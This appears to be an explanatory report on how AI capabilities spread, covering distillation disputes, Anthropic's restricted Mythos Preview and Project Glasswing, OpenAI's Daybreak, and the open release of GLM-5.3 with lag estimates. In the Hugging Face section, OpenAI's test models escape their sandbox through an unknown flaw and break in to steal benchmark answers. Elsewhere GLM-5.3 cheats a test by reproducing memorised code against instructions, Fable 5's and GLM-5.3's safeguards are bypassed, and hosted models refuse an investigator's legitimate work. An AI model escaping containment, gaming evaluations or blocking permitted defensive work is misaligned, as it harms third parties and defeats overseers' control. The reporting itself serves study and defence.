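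Most of the estimates also provide little information about reasoning models, because developers rarely disclose how much computing power they use for reinforcement learning. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that reasoning models were as large an improvement as the Transformer on some benchmarks. So OpenAI had kept one of the most valuable methods in years secret, but it became public within four months.

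### How much of this is due to publication

Better methods and data are only part of AI progress, since developers also use more computing power each year. Eli, in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collected estimates that put the share due to methods and data at between 35% and 55%. Call this share s, and let p be the fraction of it that would not have happened without open publication. The share of all progress that publication deserves credit for is then

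s × p

Nobody has measured p. It is unlikely to be close to zero, because the two most important changes in Gundlach and colleagues' analysis came from published papers, and companies other than Google and DeepMind used them heavily. It is also unlikely to be close to one, because several laboratories worked out how to build reasoning models without OpenAI's recipe. If p is between 10% and 50%, publication accounts for about 4% to 28% of recent progress. Those bounds on p are guesses, and the result depends on them.

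It is hard to measure how much open publication has sped up AI progress, because we cannot observe what would have happened without it. Papers usually bring forward discoveries that others would have made anyway, perhaps by a few months for reasoning models and by years for the Transformer. Closed laboratories also use ideas from the open literature without saying which ones. And if publication had stopped, companies might have spent more on duplicating each other's research or hiring each other's staff.

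The R1 paper probably did little to speed up the most advanced laboratories, since OpenAI already had a reasoning model and Google had released an experimental one in December 2024. It did more for university groups and companies further behind. Similarly, with GPT-2, published code helped two students far more than it could have helped Google.

### How methods spread without publication

Researchers take what they know with them when they change jobs. Bostrom counted this among the main ways ideas spread, and Epoch AI gives moves from OpenAI to the French company Mistral AI as an example. Researchers also talk to each other, and competitors can learn from a release which research directions to pursue. A small academic team with limited public information came close to matching AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months.

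SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes this as a cycle in which a leading laboratory pulls ahead with an advance, then others work out what it did and close the gap. Secrecy affects how long each cycle takes. Even with the full recipe, a follower needs computers and time. Epoch AI suggests that a new training run might take three months, during which the leader keeps improving. Leaders also copy followers, especially followers that publish their work.

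Distillation, which Meta used to make Muse Glimmer, is a more direct way to catch up. A developer can use it to gain some of a strong model's abilities without knowing how that model was trained. DeepSeek openly distilled R1 into smaller models, training them on about 800,000 examples. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6% on the AIME, not far below R1, but the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored only 28.9%.

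Some distillation happens by accident. DeepSeek found that the web pages in its base model's training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, and said it had not added them on purpose. A company that sells access to a chatbot cannot stop customers from posting the chatbot's answers online.

### The accusations against six Chinese companies

American companies and officials believe that much of the distillation is deliberate. OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese developers of it in February 2026, and Anthropic named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. On 23 April the White House alleged "industrial-scale" campaigns. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Jamestown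 Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes further accusations in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3 and claimed it equalled leading Western models.

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory about DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies accused the companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). CyberScoop reported that the companies allegedly spread millions of requests across different accounts and platforms, which would make the requests harder to notice and block.

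PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns* reported that China's embassy had called the April allegations "pure slander". In talks with American officials in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes that distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing ones. American developers also distil their own models, so much of the dispute is about how the Chinese companies got the outputs and what they had agreed to.

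The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Each account suits its side. If distillation is the main reason, American restrictions on chip sales to China may still be holding back China's own research. Chinese developers deserve more credit for their work if distillation played only a minor part.

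Epoch AI's analysis fits the second account somewhat better, though it gives distillation an important role. Epoch estimates, with little confidence, that training on a stronger model's outputs can reduce the computing power a developer needs severalfold. That would not fully make up for many Chinese companies' roughly tenfold disadvantage in computing power. Developers could obtain enough data this way to matter, since about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1 into smaller models and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. But a developer still has to do much of its own reinforcement learning for its model to reason well across many kinds of task.

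It is also unclear how much the gap has narrowed. In April 2026, Epoch AI found a fairly steady lag, and the head of Zhipu AI (also known as Z.AI) had recently said that the gap might be widening. Both assessments predate Kimi K3 and other newer models.

For a developer that wants to keep a capability to itself, distillation is harder to prevent than publication. The developer can decide not to write a paper, but every customer who pays for its model receives outputs that could help train a competitor. It can look for suspicious accounts and hide the model's reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1, or go further and refuse to sell its strongest model to the public.

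## Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026: hacking ability kept to selected defenders

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that can find software flaws and build working exploits for them, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Its stated reason was the model's hacking ability rather than distillation. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had within weeks found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

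One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. In the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most servers, the model combined several flaws into an attack that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine. Maintainers had patched all of these before the announcement.

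Anthropic attributes the model's hacking skills to its general ability to program and reason, so the company probably could not have removed them without making the model worse at ordinary programming. Instead, it restricted who could use the model. Project Glasswing gave access to 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

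In this kind of arrangement, called trusted access, a developer gives a risky capability only to vetted users, usually defenders. It closely resembles the selective sharing that Brundage and colleagues proposed in 2018 for hacking AI. Glasswing's members used the model through hosted services and did not receive its weights.

### What Anthropic withheld and what it disclosed

Anthropic withheld the model's hacking ability from the public but reported the flaws the model found to the software's maintainers, under the usual rules of coordinated disclosure. It also published the model's test scores, which showed rivals roughly how good such a model could be.

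In the open-source part of the project, Claude scans a program and lists possible flaws. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce each flaw, rates its severity and writes a report for the maintainers. Anthropic sends unchecked findings directly to the maintainers who ask for them.

For each flaw that is still secret, Anthropic publishes a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the full description of the flaw. Attackers can't work backwards from the string to the flaw. When Anthropic later publishes the description, anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the strings match, which shows that Anthropic already had the finding when it published the hash.

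### Many flaws found, few patched

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity, according to the first progress report on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model.

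Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of the findings that the model rated serious, and confirmed 90.6% as real flaws and 62.4% as both real and serious. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but with so few patches finished, that average probably reflects the quickest maintainers. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to write fixes.

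The next table covers open-source flaws of every severity. The May figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) for reports and from the Cloud Security Alliance for patches. The November figures come from Anthropic (2026) and include flaws found by its other models.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
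| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Between the two dates, reports grew by about 149 a week and patches by about 23. The share of reported flaws that were patched doubled, but the number without a known fix rose from about 1,500 to about 4,500. Most of the flaws Anthropic reported probably remain open, although some of the 4,500 are false alarms and Anthropic may have missed some fixes.

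Companies can fix flaws in their own code faster because they don't have to wait for a volunteer to read a report. In three weeks, business customers patched over 2,100 flaws with a tool based on Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy.

Outsiders have found problems with Anthropic's figures. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the public ledger about five months into the project. He counted 202 fixed flaws, while Anthropic claimed 421 on its dashboard. Among findings that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers rated 51.3% that severe. Eighteen of the flaws had a patch before Anthropic reported them. Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that the company withheld details and asked people to trust it. The hashes address part of this complaint, but only after Anthropic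 reveals the findings behind them.

### Better at building exploits than at finding flaws

The number of flaws found does not show how much of an advance the model was, because Glasswing also paid for far more searching than usual. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tried to separate the model's advance from the effect of the extra searching. It combined about 15 tests, mostly of how well a model builds exploits, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, also found a significant improvement, especially in simulated attacks with many steps.

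The gain in finding flaws was less clear. The number of serious flaws made public at 21 large organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, but older models might have found many of them with the same budget. The security company AISLE said that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier AI tools.

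So the restriction mainly withheld the ability to build exploits. Attackers need that ability more than defenders do, since a developer can often fix a flaw without knowing how to exploit it. But defenders without access also lose a way to reduce false alarms. Mythos Preview raised fewer of them than earlier models, partly because it could test a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it. Fewer false alarms save time for the people who check findings, who are the bottleneck.

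### Daybreak and the general release

OpenAI announced a comparable programme, Daybreak, on 11 May. IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race* lists partners such as Oracle and Cloudflare and describes three levels of access. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with its normal safeguards. Verified defenders got a version that refused fewer security requests, and OpenAI reserved the most capable version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for specialised work under closer control.

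OpenAI gave more weight than Anthropic to broad access, though it still decided who could use its top tier. CyberScoop quotes the company as saying it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

Its models found five exploitable bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine and more than ten bugs in Safari's browser engine. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that two days before a hacking contest, Mozilla patched a Firefox flaw found with GPT-5.5, and that five of the six teams that had registered to attack Firefox withdrew.

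By then Anthropic had released a model of the same class to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported the launch of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, nine weeks after the original restriction. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with some of the safeguards lifted, and Anthropic gave it to Glasswing's members and a few other trusted users. *Behold Mythos!* explains that filters in Fable 5 check each request for signs of hacking and several other risky subjects, and either refuse flagged requests or pass them to a weaker model.

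Three days later the US government forbade Anthropic to give any foreign national access to either model. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's filters. It said the demonstration it reviewed had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It also conceded that someone would probably find a much broader way around the filters eventually. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and access returned the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

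Filters on a hosted model protect less well than keeping the model from the public, because a clever user may get past them. But Anthropic can then block that user and improve the filters.

### How long a head start has to be

Anthropic never expected to keep this ability to itself. In April it wrote that similar models would spread before long, and it presented Glasswing as a way to give defenders time. Whether they have enough time depends on the margin

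margin = T − (F + W + I)

where T is the time until attackers have a similar ability, F is the time it takes to find and check a flaw, W is the time to write a fix, and I is the time until users install it. A negative margin is the period during which attackers can find and exploit a flaw that is still open.

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government testing centre CAISI, gives a rough value for T. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June, was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier, in February. If open models took as long to match Mythos Preview, defenders had about 120 days, until early August. The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, but held back the weights for two weeks because it considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new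 model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

In the examples below, 14 days is Anthropic's average for writing a fix, 90 days is its disclosure window, and 45 days is the time users are usually given to update. The other figures are invented.

| Software | Find and check (F) | Write a fix (W) | Install (I) | Margin if T is 120 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser with a security team and automatic updates | 21 days | 14 days | 10 days | +75 days |
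| Volunteer-run library, quick fix | 56 days | 14 days | 45 days | +5 days |
| Volunteer-run library, slow fix | 56 days | 90 days | 45 days | −71 days |
| Home router that owners rarely update | 56 days | 90 days | 365 days | −391 days |

The head start is long enough for the browser and just long enough for the library with a quick fix. Firefox is a real example close to the first row, because Mozilla could search its own code, fix what it found and send the update to users. For the router, Anthropic would have had to keep the ability away from attackers for about 17 months.

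Speeding up any of the defenders' steps helps as much as delaying the spread of the capability by the same amount of time. If more reviewers cut the library's checking time from 56 days to 14, the margin grows by six weeks, just as it would if attackers received the model six weeks later. Hiring reviewers may be easier than holding back every competing laboratory.

According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was ahead of Mythos 5 on key benchmarks by late June. This ended Anthropic's lead but not the defenders' head start, because OpenAI restricted its model too. T also differs between attackers. It could be close to zero for a spy agency that steals the weights, but for most criminals it lasts until someone releases comparable weights or finds a reliable way around a public model's filters.

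The sum also leaves out flaws that are added or found later. Developers keep adding code, and a stronger model may find flaws that Mythos Preview missed, so defenders will need another head start each time.

### Who counts as a defender

The policy group IAPS wrote in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* that Glasswing limited the model to a few major technology companies. These companies protect billions of users, so they were a sensible place to start. But they also gained early use of a valuable product, while hospitals and small security firms had to rely on weaker models. The companies' competitors and the public had no say in the choice.

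In response, Anthropic has given access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, and in October it opened three levels of access to security professionals who apply and qualify. It also suggested that an independent body might eventually run such work, which would be better than letting a company that sells the model decide who gets access. A government would not necessarily decide more fairly or openly. The June order gave no specific reasons, and Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

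Anthropic partly included small projects from the beginning by scanning their code and letting maintainers apply for access, but the maintainers' main problem was a lack of time. In June, OpenAI tried to help with Patch the Planet, in which engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits check findings and help write the fixes. In the first week, they found hundreds of bugs and submitted 64 proposed code changes across 19 projects, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). More than 30 projects had agreed to take part, including curl and the programming language Python (ITPro). This helps maintainers more than another list of flaws would, but it reaches few of the projects that need it.

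Others object that the announcement did harm because every rival laboratory learned from it that training could produce such a model. OpenAI probably learned little, since GPT-5.5 was already close. Z.ai, which trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, may have learned more, though it might have planned that training anyway. Anthropic could hardly have kept the model secret while recruiting some 50 organisations and sending maintainers hundreds of reports. Secrecy would also have prevented it from warning everyone else to install updates faster. Anthropic could, however, have published less about the model's scores.

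A writer at Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to focus on securing their systems. This is a good argument against relying on restriction for years, but a weaker one against a restriction of a few months, which is useful mainly because it gives people time to secure their systems.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face needed a capable model to investigate, but neither laboratory had chosen it as a trusted defender. OpenAI had been testing several models on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. One was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. The models had no direct internet access, only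 a connection to a server that supplied software packages. OpenAI (2026) reported that they found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software and used it to get online.

The models then worked out that Hugging Face might store the answers to the test. They got into its systems through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and took test solutions from its main database. The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July and involved about 17,600 actions, most of which failed (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). The models also used accounts on four other services. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models and datasets it hosts.

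Hugging Face detected the intrusion with monitoring software that uses language models to sort security alerts. Its staff had to review more than 17,000 logged events to find out what the intruder had done, and they first tried using leading closed models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that this meant submitting real attack commands, which the providers' filters blocked because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work.

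The team switched to GLM-5.2, whose weights it could run on its own computers, so it did not have to send the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company. The model helped reconstruct the attack in hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face did not yet know whose models had attacked it. It made the break-in public on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its role on 21 July. OpenAI says its own security team discovered the unusual activity. Forlini, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI did not realise its models were responsible until after Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted the prototype.

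OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme only after the attack. Companies can apply in advance, but many will not know they need access until someone breaks in, and by then they cannot wait for approval. Hugging Face advises other defenders to prepare before an attack by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. It added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

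The incident is good evidence that open weights help defenders, but not that defenders need open weights as capable as Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 was good enough to analyse the logs, though it was about five months behind Anthropic's best public models in July, judging by CAISI's comparison with Opus 4.6. Publishing a model at that level helps attackers less than publishing the strongest one.

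## GLM-5.3, August 2026: similar hacking ability released to everyone

The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, made GLM-5.2, the open model that Hugging Face used to investigate the July break-in. On 14 August it announced the successor, GLM-5.3, and said the new model could do difficult programming and security work almost as well as the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI. By the end of the month anyone could download it. In April Anthropic had limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders so that they could prepare before attackers had a similar model, but the release of GLM-5.3 gave attackers and most defenders access to one on the same day.

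### A two-week delay

Security researchers had been worried since Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported their concern that it made advanced hacking much cheaper and more accessible. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argued that it mattered more to real attackers than Mythos Preview did. He argued that most criminal groups aren't held back by any single task, such as writing exploits, and would gain more from an AI agent that helps at every stage of a break-in and runs privately on their own computers.

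Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 and strengthened its safeguards for two weeks before releasing the weights. During that time, selected partners and verified users could use the model's most sensitive functions through a "trusted access" programme, according to KrASIA. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026)).

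Z.ai presented the model as a tool for defence. It launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan program code for flaws, and said the model had already found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) adds that Z.ai rated 1,097 of these medium to high severity and that some were about 40 years old. WIRED's *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) called the model a possible gift to companies that want a cheaper way to search their systems. A small software firm that Anthropic had not selected could now run such searches on its own hardware without anyone's permission.

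The company also had commercial reasons to release another strong open model. Its shares rose more than 2,000% between its January stock market listing and late June, as GLM-5.2 attracted attention, but fell 3.6% on the day it announced GLM-5.3.

According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded on 17 August by warning about open-weight models whose hacking skills are at or near the best available. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at building exploits. They have set no end date for this requirement, whereas Z.ai's restriction was temporary from the start.

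The two weeks gave Z.ai time for safety checks but left defenders little time to prepare. Writing a fix for a serious flaw takes two weeks by Anthropic's average, and users then have to install it. Defenders got most of their head start from Anthropic's earlier restriction. The period from 7 April to the end of August was nearly 21 weeks, over three weeks longer than the 120 days open models would have needed to catch up at GLM-5.2's pace. The volunteer-run library with a slow fix in the previous section's example would still have needed more than six more weeks.

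Z.ai said it screened risky requests to GLM-5.3, monitored the model's work and trained it to reject malicious tasks. Only the training protects a downloaded copy, and people can often undo that training.

### More training on the same base model

GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, according to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives 320 billion, but that is the size of a different model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as NVIDIA's *GLM-5.3 Flash* confirms.

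Hugging Face's record of the release, *GLM-5.3* (2026), lists about 755 gigabytes of files, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Running the full model privately therefore requires owning or renting a server with several specialised chips. This excludes some petty criminals but is unlikely to stop an established ransomware gang. Other developers have posted 37 compressed versions, which need less memory but may perform worse.

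Hugging Face has counted more than 400,000 downloads of GLM-5.3 in one month. Downloads don't measure how many people use the model, because one company may download it many times and a hosting service may download it once for thousands of customers.

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes every improvement to further training. Axios reported that part of this training let the model practise security tasks in controlled environments, but Z.ai wrote that the model's hacking ability still "developed faster than we expected". Keeping GLM-5.3 private would have had limited benefit, because GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June and another developer with enough computing power and suitable practice tasks could have tried to make a similar improvement. Releasing a strong general model may therefore give others most of what they need to build a good hacking model.

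### Z.ai's own tests

Z.ai published results on three tests of hacking ability. CyberGym tests whether a model can find and confirm known flaws in real programs. ExploitBench and ExploitGym measure how well a model can turn a flaw into a working attack.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (1,507 tasks) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench (41 flaws) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
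| ExploitGym, tasks solved in 2 hours (of 869) | 29 | 105 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in 6 hours (of 869) | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

(The Reuters journalists Baptista and Chen attribute the Claude results to Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5.)

GLM-5.3's lead over Claude on CyberGym, about 11 tasks out of 1,507, is too small to mean much, since Z.ai ran each task only once. GLM-5.3 was clearly behind the best American models at building exploits, but more than twice as good as GLM-5.2.

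By these figures, the release gave everyone nearly the best available ability to find flaws, while only closed models had the best ability to exploit them. That is fairly good for defenders, who need exploits less than attackers do. But Z.ai's model had improved most at exploitation, and an attacker needs only a model good enough to exploit the target.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built ExploitBench from 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model earns partial credit for each step towards a full attack, so its percentage score is not the share of flaws it fully exploited. The first step is to make V8 run the faulty code and crash. Later steps include reading and changing memory at will and taking over the order in which instructions run. At the last step, the attacker can run any code on the target.

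In a July test, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 a score of 32%, although the model did not reach the last step for any of the 41 flaws. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview reached the last step for 21 of them. GLM-5.3's score of 54.4% therefore does not mean that it can fully exploit about half of the flaws.

The joint British and American test offers some support for Z.ai's measurements. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on that test, close to the 24.4% Z.ai reported. Z.ai's figure for Kimi K3 is 32.2%.

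Because ExploitGym limits time, its scores partly depend on how fast a model runs. Z.ai adjusted the time to each model's usual speed, which it took to be 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. Writing continuously for two hours at those speeds, GLM-5.3 could produce about 828,000 tokens and Kimi K3 288,000. Speed helps someone in a hurry, but it would matter less to an attacker who has a week.

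### What Anthropic and others found

On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) published Anthropic's own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. GLM-5.3 built a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), according to Blanco (2026) in *GLM-5.3*. If the attempts were independent, two equally good models would typically differ by about ten successes by chance, so this test does not show that either was better.

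A model with a 12% success rate can improve its odds by trying again. If each attempt on a flaw had an independent 12% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 72%. The real figure would be lower, because some flaws are probably beyond the model. Attempts can also be cheap. The French news site Le Fil IA (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3-Flash, the smaller version, built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40.

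Fasano and his colleagues also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that the release significantly increased the hacking ability available to malicious people, though they accepted that it could also help defenders.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai. It sells closed models and had restricted Mythos Preview on the grounds that such an ability was dangerous, so it benefits if customers and governments believe a free rival is unsafe. This is a reason to look for confirmation from other sources.

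Two other evaluations support the main findings. In an assessment published on 17 September, the US testing centre CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Le Fil IA reports that CAISI's tests confirm Anthropic's conclusions, though CAISI published first and so was not checking Anthropic's experiments. In an evaluation published on 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to write attack code was more than double its predecessor's (日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026)). This agrees with Z.ai's results on ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

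The security company Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could carry out whole attacks, using 13 scenarios based on real incidents. The model had to choose a route through a simulated network, coordinate steps that depended on one another and recover from failures. It completed three of the scenarios at least once. In those runs, it used its access to one application to reach internal services and worked across several machines to get the target data. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that this was Irregular's strongest result for an openly available model. The model refused none of the tasks, which fits Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak.

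Irregular also found a reason to distrust some tests of how well models find flaws. Its researchers planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in about 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model had reconstructed some of the original code from memory. A model that remembers the original can look for what has changed, which is easier than finding an unknown flaw. Even when Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to write out code it remembered, the model repeatedly did so.

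Irregular has seen closed models use memorized code too, so memorization does not explain GLM-5.3's results relative to theirs. But it may cause tests like CyberGym to overstate how well all recent models find unknown flaws. Z.ai blocked most of the internet and removed the record of past code changes from its tests, but neither step removes what a model memorized in training. Memorized code from popular programs would still help in a real attack, because attackers often target those programs.

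### How many months open models are behind

The open-closed lag is the number of months by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. To measure it, a researcher tests an open model, finds the first closed model that did about as well, and subtracts their release dates:

lag = release date of the open model − release date of the matching closed model

In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), put open models four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* used GLM-5.3 to estimate a lag of six to seven months. The table includes a rough lag calculated from Anthropic's comparison with Mythos Preview.

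| Who tested | Open model | Did about as well as | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, overall hacking ability | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, index of hacking ability | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier | 6 to 7 months |
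| Anthropic, building exploits | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 4 to 5 months |

The estimates differ partly because the tests measure different things. AISI used 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as working out what a program does without its source code. The tasks ranged from ones for a data analyst with little security knowledge to ones for an expert with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

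AISI uses simulated networks to test whether a model can keep an attack going. The best known, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then got stuck. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for that step or was bad at managing a long task. AISI treats the longer lag on these networks as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

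Irregular's results also suggest that open models are further behind in long attacks. Irregular first saw a similar pattern of success in GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3.

The estimates also depend on when closed models improve. Suppose that Opus 4.6 scored 50 on some test in February and Mythos Preview scored 80 in April. An open model that scored 79 in August would have caught up only with Opus 4.6, for a lag of six months. One more point would reduce the lag to four months. Researchers can avoid such jumps by fitting a trend line through the closed models' scores, but they may then be comparing the open model with a closed model that never existed.

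GLM-5.3's lag also depends on the starting date. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, but the public could not use a Claude model of that class until Fable 5 came out on 9 June. GLM-5.3's weights came out less than three months after that. A defender in Project Glasswing would count from April, but a criminal who could get around Fable 5's filters might already have had some of the ability in June.

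It is unclear whether open models are catching up faster in hacking than in other work. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was about six months behind in general ability, where it matched GPT-5.2, but only four months behind in hacking. Epoch AI's estimates suggest the opposite. In May it put the general lag at four months, which is shorter than its later estimate for hacking. Because the tests and dates differ so much, the evidence supports only a rough estimate of a four to seven month lag.

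Open models that lag in ability can still be competitive on value for money. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt at one of its simulated networks cost $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't try to get the best possible performance out of them.

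AISI warned in July that its estimate was not a prediction of how soon open models would match Mythos Preview. If Anthropic's exploit test is right, an open model matched it in August, well within the range of AISI's estimate.

### Whether the feared attacks followed

Nathan Lambert, the researcher who has long argued for open models, said on 6 October that people who wanted to restrict open-weight models had in effect made a testable prediction, and that GLM-5.3 had tested it. The model had reached the level they feared, he argued, but more than a month after the release of its weights there was little public evidence of a change. Blanco reported that no one had by then publicly attributed a serious attack to the model.

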